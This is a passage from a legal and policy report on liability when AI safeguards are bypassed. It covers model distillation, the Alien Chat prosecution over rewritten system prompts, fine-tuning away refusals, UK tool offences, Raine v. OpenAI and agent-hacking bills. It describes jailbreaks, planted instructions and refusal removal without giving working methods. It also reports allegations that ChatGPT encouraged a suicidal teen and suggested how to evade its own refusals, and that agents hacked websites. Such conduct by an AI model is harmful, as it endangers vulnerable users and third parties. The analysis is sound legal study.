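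### After a ban: *Facebook v. Power Ventures*

The CFAA is more useful against people who return after the owner has personally told them to stop. The Ninth Circuit established this in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website where people could manage several social-media accounts together. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook wrote to Power telling it to stop and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

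The court held that Power's access was unauthorised once it received the letter, and that the users' permission could not replace Facebook's. But it also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act, and that getting around an IP address block would not have been enough either, because people cannot tell from such a block why they were denied access.

Pathway Medical cited the case only for the point about terms of use. The rest of the decision would have helped OpenEvidence, which says that Pathway returned after receiving such a letter. The Massachusetts court was free to disagree with the Ninth Circuit, and since *Van Buren* it has been less certain that a letter can make further access unauthorised.

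In distillation cases, it is hard to prove that the order reached the right people. If Anthropic bans an account opened under a false name, a laboratory in Beijing can plausibly claim never to have heard of the ban. A letter to the laboratory's headquarters would remove that excuse. Any employee who then used another account on the laboratory's behalf would be in much the same position as Power. It should make no difference if a reseller supplied the account, because a reseller cannot override Anthropic's refusal, just as Facebook's users could not override Facebook's.

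A laboratory could escape this reasoning by buying finished collections of answers from a reseller, because only the reseller would have accessed Claude. The CFAA also provides little compensation. The trial court eventually awarded Facebook just under $80,000. The Act mainly covers the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, so Anthropic could not easily recover the value of the skill that a competitor had copied.

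### The memorandum and the bill

Private lawsuits look unpromising, and export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale as of June, according to Osmonbekov (2026). The government did use those controls that month in response to a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5. The three largest American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead began sharing information on suspected distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

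On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, which states that foreign entities based mainly in China are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It says the government will share information with American companies, develop good defensive practice with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. It creates no offence or penalty. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticises the memorandum for not identifying the powers the government would use. The State Department reportedly raised the matter with Beijing on 24 April.

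The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would go further. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the Act's text to another bill.

The Act would apply to closed models that American companies own. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities to build or improve another model, if the questioner does any one of these things:

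- gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the answers to train another model.

The government could infer the questioner's purpose from the volume and timing of the requests, their focus on particular skills and the coordinated use of several accounts. This would fit the evidence Anthropic describes, in which the pattern matters more than any single question. The Act also covers foreign resellers that knowingly supply accounts to people whom a provider's terms exclude because of their location.

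The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to assess who has carried out such attacks, and would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would vote on whether to add the companies responsible to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. The President could also freeze those companies' property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them.

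These measures would make distillation harder without giving Anthropic a right to sue. An export restriction would not by itself stop a laboratory from opening another false account. IAPS wants Congress to declare that the companies identified have engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft, which would allow further sanctions under a 2022 statute. The declaration would also let the government avoid deciding whether a model's skill is a trade secret.

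NSTM-4 has been government policy since April and needs no vote, but the bill was still before Congress in July. If it has not become law by the time the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Information sharing also raises a competition law problem, because the companies that want to share are rivals. Just Security argues that narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts would probably be lawful, but that without official guidance, cautious company lawyers will limit them. It recommends a statement like the one American competition authorities issued on cybersecurity in 2014, followed by statutory protection. H.R. 8283 would let companies report attacks to the government in confidence but does not settle what they may tell each other. Senator Adam Schiff has a separate bill on information sharing.

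### How broad should the ban be?

The bill's third condition is the most doubtful, because it depends on the provider's terms. Suppose a British university opens a paid account in its own name, collects 5,000 answers from an American model and trains a small model on them for a study of bias. If the provider's terms forbid this, the university has carried out a "model extraction attack". It also becomes an "entity of concern", a label the bill applies to any foreign organisation that makes such an attack, not only to those in China or Russia. Officials would be unlikely to sanction the university, but the definition does not exempt it.

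The bill might also have covered Pathway, a Canadian company. Pathway allegedly used a misrepresented credential to extract a system prompt that would improve its own AI system, though a court would have to decide whether a system prompt is one of a model's "capabilities".

Maldonado supports the bill but, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, proposes limiting the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. Maldonado also wants the bill to explicitly protect academic research, security testing and open-source development, and to require a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. The summary matters because the evidence would probably come largely from the accused companies' competitors.

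Distillation itself is ordinary and lawful, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate training method. Tech.co's *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* reports that some people welcome its use between rival companies because it makes it harder for any one laboratory to dominate. Sanctions on the developer of a Chinese open-weight model could hurt American firms that have built products on that model.

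Critics also point out that the providers trained their models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over copied books. A provider that defends training on published books as fair use is in a weak position to argue that training on its own published answers is theft. The criticism is much weaker against a rule that prohibits using false identities and evading bans, which would still let anyone with an honest account learn from the answers. Maldonado's narrower definition would come close to such a rule.

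## Operators who remove the safeguards: the Alien Chat prosecution and downloadable models

Operators have less to hide from a provider than a laboratory that copies Claude through false accounts, because providers expect operators to write their own system prompts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it without a provider watching. China has jailed operators for what their altered models produced, and Britain has legislated against some altered models themselves. The European Union treats people who modify a model as its provider only if they do so on a very large scale.

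### The Alien Chat app

Two developers, whom most reports call Wang and Li to hide their identities, launched the companion app Alien Chat in 2023. It ran on language models developed abroad and promised young people intimacy and emotional support. Cao reports in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (2026) that by April 2024 the app had more than 116,000 users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in fees. Users complained to the authorities, and police arrested both developers that month.

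The Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai found that the pair had repeatedly rewritten the system prompt to bypass the model's limits on sexual content. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they also ranked the most popular characters and offered rewards to attract users. They reviewed the characters' background stories but not the conversations, and they never carried out the security assessment that Chinese rules on generative AI required.

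The evidence about the conversations came from a random sample of 12,495 chat passages from 150 paying users. Police examiners classed 3,618 of the passages (29%) as obscene, according to the *Yangtse Evening Post* (扬子晚报) report *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). The obscene passages came from 141 of the 150 users, which suggests that obscene chat was a normal part of the paid service. The sample left out free users, who made up about four-fifths of all users.

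In September 2025 the court convicted both developers of making obscene material for profit. It sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to one and a half.

### The defence and the appeal

Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, set out the defence in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). He said Wang had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that the foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual text anyway. He argued that it was hard to identify any harm to society because users had steered the conversations towards sexual content and nobody else saw them. Zhou thought a warning or an order to fix the app would have been enough for a start-up that had not developed the underlying model.

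Zhou's best argument was that the developers' edits did not produce the obscene text if the model would have written the same text under an innocent system prompt. The first court had found that the model would not have kept generating obscene content without the edits. Zhou asked the appeal court to test this by experiment and to hear technical experts. The judges chose their own expert, who gave evidence in May 2026 on matters such as whether the model had obvious defects, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). But even a favourable experiment might not have cleared Wang, because an operator who knows that a model tends to produce obscene text and charges people to use it still profits from that text.

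On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld both sentences but changed the offence to making and disseminating obscene material for profit. The authorities had disagreed from the start about whether the offence was making, disseminating or both, according to 刘's *Beijing News* report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026). Police detained Wang for making obscene material. Prosecutors approved the arrest for making and disseminating it, then charged only dissemination, and the first court convicted only for making.

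The wording of the offence fits somebody who makes a thing and then spreads it. Neither verb fits a chatbot comfortably, because its text is created as it reaches its one reader. The first court had accepted that the private chats lacked the usual features of dissemination. By adding dissemination, the appeal court seems to have decided that delivering text separately to thousands of paying customers is enough to qualify.

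Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objects that developers supply a tool and at most help users make obscene material. Yan questions punishing developers for that help when nobody charges the users.

A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, rejected a similar argument in a case that became known in October 2026. It jailed six people who had jailbroken a model and sold sexual chats and pictures made with it, according to the *Legal Daily* (法治日报) article *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users acted only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the output. That reasoning is convincing when an operator has tuned the model to produce such material, but it would be much weaker if users had bypassed the safeguards themselves.

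### Output and profit

The Chinese offence does not mention safeguards. Wang and Li would have been just as guilty if they had trained a model without limits and sold the same conversations. They would not have committed this offence by removing the limits and using the model only to write malware. The edits to the system prompt mattered because they helped prove intent and helped the court treat the developers, rather than the users, as the makers of the conversations. None of the reported charges concerned access to the foreign provider's computers. An American or British prosecutor would find it even harder to treat an operator's system prompt as hacking than a user's jailbreak, because the provider invites operators to write such prompts.

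The length of the sentences did not closely match the income either. The Yuyao group took about 170,000 yuan, less than a twentieth of Alien Chat's income, yet the longest sentence in the group was three years and ten months, only two months shorter than Wang's. But the group's model had produced more than 370,000 pictures. One of the judges said that courts should partly discount such totals, since AI can easily produce pictures in bulk.

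### What remains when the model is on someone's own machine

Retraining a downloaded model doesn't require accessing anyone else's computer, so the access offences do not apply. Section 1201 is also of little use, because the developer has already handed over the whole file and a trained refusal does not restrict access to the file.

Unlike DeepSeek's licence for R1, Meta's usage policy for its Llama models bars people from deliberately removing safety measures. To enforce the policy, Meta would have to find out about the breach, and would then have trouble showing that it had lost any money. Copyright might offer a stronger remedy if using the model after breaking the licence were infringement. But Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable, because a computer rather than a human author produces them. A licence is weaker still against someone who gets the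 altered model from a third party and never agreed to Meta's terms.

Laws on output still cover crimes that people commit with an altered model, but they usually apply only after somebody has produced or attempted something harmful. They also may not cover a person who alters a model and passes it on without using it.

### Britain's offence covering the tool

Britain has tried to close that gap for child sexual abuse images. Making, possessing or distributing such images, including AI-generated ones, was already a crime. The models that offenders had adapted to produce these images were not illegal, even though some offenders were selling the models at a significant profit, according to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025.

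Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating these images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a file of model weights or a website that runs the model. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone had produced an image, made money, accessed a computer without authorisation or broken a licence.

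People accused of possessing or supplying a tool have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. People who received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time have a defence to possession. The Act also protects the intelligence agencies, people investigating crime, and the communications regulator Ofcom when it is doing its online safety work. It protects internet companies that unknowingly host such a tool if they remove it promptly once they know.

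The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The Act contains no general exemption for them, so their protection depends on the words "for use". A company that releases an ordinary image model has not made it to create abuse images, even if somebody later misuses it. The case is harder when a person strips every safeguard from an image model and publishes it, knowing that some people will use it to make abuse images. If "for use" refers to the purpose of the alteration, that knowledge alone may not be enough for an offence, and removing safeguards in general remains legal.

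The definition of a "thing" could also cover a jailbreak. A saved prompt is information in electronic form, and someone who wrote it to get these images out of a commercial model would have made it for the prohibited use. A court could then convict without deciding whether a safeguard counts as a barrier to access, the question that makes it so uncertain whether the CFAA covers jailbreaking.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a note for police forces by the law firm DWF. In late August the official text still marked the offence as not in force anywhere in the United Kingdom. Under the Act's commencement section, the Secretary of State chooses the starting date for England and Wales, the Scottish Ministers for Scotland, and the Department of Justice for Northern Ireland. The Act also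 contains a separate offence concerning tools that generate purported intimate images.

### The defence for authorised testers

When a developer tests whether its model can produce abuse images, a successful test creates an illegal image. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained in November 2025 that companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

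Parliament therefore gave the Secretary of State power to create a testing defence by regulation. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes a plan to let technology companies and child-safety charities examine models before release as "authorised testers". The regulations can also allow approved organisations to possess the adapted models, for instance to study what the models can do. The defence can cover extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent, as well as child abuse images.

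The power does not protect anyone until ministers use it, and Parliament must first approve a draft of the regulations, according to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Testers outside the approved organisations would still be at risk, however good their motives. This restriction is reasonable here because an open exception would give offenders an easy excuse, but it would be a poor model for research on less dangerous material.

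### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Someone who modifies such a model may also become a provider. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested, as a rule of thumb, that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

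Retraining a language model to remove its safeguards takes far less computing power than training it in the first place. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model's weights) multiplied by the amount of text processed, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Retraining does not change the number of parameters, so comparing the amounts of text used in training and retraining gives a good estimate of how much less computing power retraining takes.

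DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, a third of which is about 4.9 trillion. Suppose someone retrains the model on 1,000-token examples, and the model processes each example three times.

| Number of examples | Tokens processed | Share of original training | How far below the one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 million | 0.00002% | About 1.6 million times |
| 10,000 | 30 million | 0.0002% | About 160,000 times |
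| 1,000,000 | 3 billion | 0.02% | About 1,600 times |

Ten thousand examples would be a high estimate of what the person needs to weaken a model's refusals, and even a million would leave them far below the threshold. The real gap is slightly larger because DeepSeek trained R1 further after building the base model.

The Commission had a sensible reason to set the computing threshold high. Thousands of businesses retrain models for ordinary purposes, such as answering customers in Danish, and few of them could manage the paperwork expected of a large AI developer. But removing most of a model's refusals can take little computing power, so someone could make a model willing to help with crimes without becoming a provider, even though a company that used far more computing power to teach it Danish could become one.

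The guidelines are not binding, and a regulator could argue that a small modification had changed a model enough to matter. The person who made it would still have to obey the criminal law and any rules that apply to a product built on the altered model. Lowering the threshold would do little about anonymous modifiers. The Commission would have to set it at about two parts in a million to cover the person with 10,000 examples, and that would also cover almost every business that retrains a model.

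### Removing the knowledge before release

A developer can instead try to limit a model's harmful abilities, so that people who remove its safeguards have less to misuse. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model on 23 October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

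The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so the public still received a much better hacking tool. Finding and exploiting software flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep. Removing material should work better when the danger comes from specialised facts that a model cannot easily work out from the rest of its training.

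The advantage of this approach is that every downloaded copy has the same weakness, whether or not its user runs a filter. It is also harder to undo than a trained refusal, because retraining must add missing knowledge rather than just remove a refusal. Attackers can still collect material on cyberattacks and train the model on it, or give the model the relevant documents while it works. Moonshot cannot stop them, and it cannot restore the missing skill only for security teams testing their own defences with the model.

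## When a user gets past the safeguards, who is liable? Raine v. OpenAI

Chinese courts jailed operators for what their altered models produced. In the United States, families of people who died have sued a provider, OpenAI. In one of these cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company has answered that the user got past its safeguards. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, brought the case after he died by suicide in April 2025.

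### The suit and OpenAI's answer

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the suit in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for harm the product causes even if the maker took care, whereas negligence requires that the maker was careless.

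The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son, Adam, over months of conversation, and that OpenAI could have stopped it. In their complaint, they say OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They also say the company already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

In its November answer, OpenAI argued that if anything could be called a cause of Adam's death, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* lists the three terms the company relied on: teenagers need a parent's consent, users may not bypass protective measures, and nobody may use ChatGPT for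 suicide or self-harm.

OpenAI's lawyers say the model pointed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get past its warnings, The Decoder reports. The family replies that OpenAI released the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. OpenAI says the family quoted the chats selectively, but it filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account against them.

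As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence, and there are no reports of a trial or settlement in the case.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts distinguish a product from the ideas it contains. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that the information in the book was not a product, but suggested that software might be one. Both sides in *Raine* can cite the decision, because a chatbot is software that allegedly does harm through words.

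In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother brought product claims over a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's death. A federal judge in Florida allowed the claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, a complaint that ChatGPT failed to check a user's age or end a dangerous conversation has a better chance than a complaint about a particular sentence it wrote.

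In 2023, a California judge took a stricter view and ruled that social networks were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them. The Raines could therefore lose on strict liability and still win on negligence.

OpenAI also relies on Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence looks weak because ChatGPT generated the answers itself, and because the Ninth Circuit held in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) that Section 230 did not stop parents from suing over the design of an app.

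### When misuse excuses the maker

A California manufacturer must design for the uses of its product that it can reasonably foresee, including misuse. Car makers, for example, must allow for crashes. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the manufacturer proves that it was so "highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore be treated as the sole cause of the harm.

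"Unforeseeable" is therefore the most important word in OpenAI's list, because a use can be unauthorised and unintended and still be one the company should have designed for.

OpenAI will find it hard to show that it could not have foreseen what happened. It had trained ChatGPT to respond to talk of self-harm and had written a rule against such use, so it plainly expected some users to try. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

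Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. Since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California juries have divided responsibility between a careless user and the maker of a defective product. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and put 30% of the fault on the user, the family would receive $7 million. The jury would compare a 16-year-old's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence and experience.

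OpenAI may do better with an argument about causation, which does not depend on how easily users could get past the safeguards. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death. A California appeals court recognised exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), including for cases where the negligence caused a mental condition that left the person unable to control the impulse to kill themselves. OpenAI has said that its defence will involve "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health, presumably to show that ChatGPT did not cause his condition.

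In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI instead argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is more persuasive if the gunman kept his plan hidden than if his chats revealed it.

### Can terms of use bind a minor?

In California a minor can make a contract but can also cancel it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies within that period, the heirs or the representative of the estate can cancel it. The Raines could therefore probably cancel their son's agreement with OpenAI.

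OpenAI might cite *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2014), in which a federal court in California refused to let teenagers reject Facebook's terms while they kept using the site. But Adam's estate is not trying to keep using ChatGPT. The parental consent rule also gives OpenAI little protection if it let teenagers open accounts without checking that a parent had agreed.

Even a binding agreement would not decide the case. The California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) that a car dealer could not use a contract to escape strict liability for a defective car. In addition, the wrongful death claim belongs to the parents, who were not parties to their son's agreement.

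The terms help OpenAI more as evidence that it warned its users. A jury might give that warning little weight, since few teenagers read terms of use and a warning does not excuse a maker that could easily have made the product safer.

### A careless user or a defective product?

OpenAI can argue that a safeguard is not defective just because a determined person can defeat it. US rules on child-resistant medicine packaging accept some failures. They require that at least 80% of the children in a test be unable to open the package after seeing an adult do it. They also require that most older adults be able to open it, because a package nobody could open would be useless.

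A chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would similarly fail bereaved people, nurses and people who need to talk. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of OpenAI's 800 million weekly users would flag about 800,000 people a week. Users who lie about their reasons make detection harder still. OpenAI could also cite *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in which New York's highest court refused to hold the maker of a moulding machine liable after a factory cut a hole in the machine's safety gate.

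The family can answer that the factory had to cut through metal, whereas Adam only typed messages, as every chatbot user does. They allege that ChatGPT itself gave him the idea for getting round its refusals. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which are the kind its most dependent users have. Henderson and Lemley's point that people get past safeguards by accident also helps the family, because a maker can hardly call an accident extraordinary misuse.

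The 100 referrals to sources of help are evidence for both sides. They show that OpenAI's safeguard often worked, but also that its system repeatedly detected a user in danger and then continued the conversation.

California's rules on defective design favour the family. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. On the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. OpenAI would have to explain why it was better to keep answering than to end the conversation or alert a parent. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. In a strict liability case, the jury may consider such later improvements as evidence that a safer design was possible.

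Liability should therefore depend more on what the provider could have noticed than on how easily the user got past a safeguard. One plausible lie in a short conversation points to the user's responsibility, but hundreds of flagged messages in a single account point to a defect, even if some of the user's explanations were false.

### The European rules from 9 December

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly settles several of these questions. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must have national laws implementing it in force by then.

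| Question | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Unsettled for chatbots | Yes, including software that people use online, but information alone is not |
| Must the maker allow for misuse? | Yes, if it is reasonably foreseeable | Yes, if it is reasonably foreseeable; the preamble mentions the behaviour of children |
| Is cybersecurity part of safety? | A jury may consider it | A court must consider cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety |
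| Can the user's own fault reduce compensation? | Yes | Yes, even to nothing |
| Can a third party's part in the harm reduce it? | Yes for non-financial losses, no for financial ones | No |
| Can a contract exclude liability to the injured person? | Not strict product liability | No |

The rule on third parties matters when one person manipulates an AI system and another gets hurt. Suppose an attacker takes control of a household robot through a security flaw and the robot injures a visitor. If the flaw made the robot defective, its maker must compensate the visitor in full and can then try to recover the money from the attacker. The rule would not have helped the Raines, because the person who allegedly got past the safeguards was the one who died. A European court could reduce compensation because of the user's fault, as a Californian jury could.

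The directive gives claimants more help with evidence. A court can order a provider to disclose relevant documents, and must presume that the product was defective if the provider refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, so the outcome of some of these cases could depend on regulators' robustness standards. If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove fully, they may only need to show that a defect was likely.

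The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so it would not compensate a company that lost trade secrets through planted instructions. A model already on the market stays under the older rules unless its provider substantially modifies it. Providers now release new models every few months, so the new rules should soon cover most models in use.

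### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Many of the allegations resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

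The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Misuse is a weaker defence against a deception claim, because many state consumer-protection laws let an attorney general seek penalties without proving that a particular person was harmed. The court can focus on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true. If users could easily get past the protections, that would support the states' case, whatever the users' motives.

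In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the Raines, announced three more private suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### The bills in Congress

At a hearing on 30 September, senators discussed liability for a different kind of harm, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other companies. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said that people who make a product recklessly should be responsible for the damage. He also wanted users to be liable for deploying agents recklessly, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

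Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the CFAA (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). People who run an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face both if they failed to add reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

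Almost any good programming agent can be used for hacking, so most developers would meet the knowledge test. Their liability would then depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence case. After the espionage campaign through Claude Code, a prosecutor could have examined Anthropic's safeguards as well as the spies' lies. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. That would be a severe penalty for failing to know something they should have known, since serious crimes in American law usually require intent or at least recklessness.

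Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed strict liability for serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyber incidents, and a right for consumers to sue developers under the CFAA. Under strict liability, victims would not have to argue about whether a safeguard was reasonable, but developers would have to pay for some attacks they could not have prevented.

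An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply more directly to a case like *Raine*. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, and would cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. It would apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. According to PolicyRisk, it also treats risks as probably not obvious to users under 18, which would make it harder to blame a teenager for ignoring a danger.

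The bill could also make users liable. It defines a "deployer" broadly enough to include people who use an AI system for personal purposes, and it treats deployers as developers if they intentionally misuse the system contrary to its intended use. A jailbreaker who injured someone could therefore be sued as if they had made the product. CongressDocket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* notes that if the developer has not specified the intended use, it can be inferred from the market and the way the product is distributed. Developers would have a reason to define the intended use narrowly, but they would remain liable for any defect of their own that contributed to the harm.

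In a statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley defends the bill by comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. The comparison gives a reason for a maker to pay for a defect, but it doesn't show how to divide responsibility when a user has worked to defeat a safety feature.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026:

- **AI Agent Accountability Act:** Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the senators as having introduced it, while LaCasse mentions only plans to do so.
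- **AI LEAD Act:** the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk lists no recorded votes.
- **GUARD Act:** the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. It would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).
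- **CLAIM Act:** Representative Lori Trahan proposed it in October to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that negotiators were also discussing a duty on developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". These bills, like the distillation bill, will lapse if Congress has not passed them by early January 2027.

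## What AI statutes require developers to withstand and report

Product liability makes a provider pay after somebody has been hurt. The EU AI Act and three American state laws give developers earlier duties, such as guarding a model's weights and telling the authorities about serious incidents. Only the EU law directly requires some AI systems to resist manipulation. The state laws mostly require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They would not require developers to report EchoLeak, the espionage campaign through Claude Code or an attack like Storm-2139's.

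### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or mark exams, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(5) also requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

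This wording fits planted instructions better than jailbreaks. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is an outsider trying to change the output of an employer's hiring tool. An employer who uses prompts to bypass the same tool's safeguards is an authorised user, so the provider could argue that the fifth paragraph does not apply. The provider would still have to plan for such jailbreaks, because Article 9 requires it to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

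Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Article 15 would therefore cover a hiring tool built on Claude, but not the coding agent that the spies used.

The duty was originally meant to apply from August 2026. Amendments made that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. National market surveillance authorities will enforce it, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A breach could also help an injured person prove a defect under the new product liability rules.

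### The largest general-purpose models

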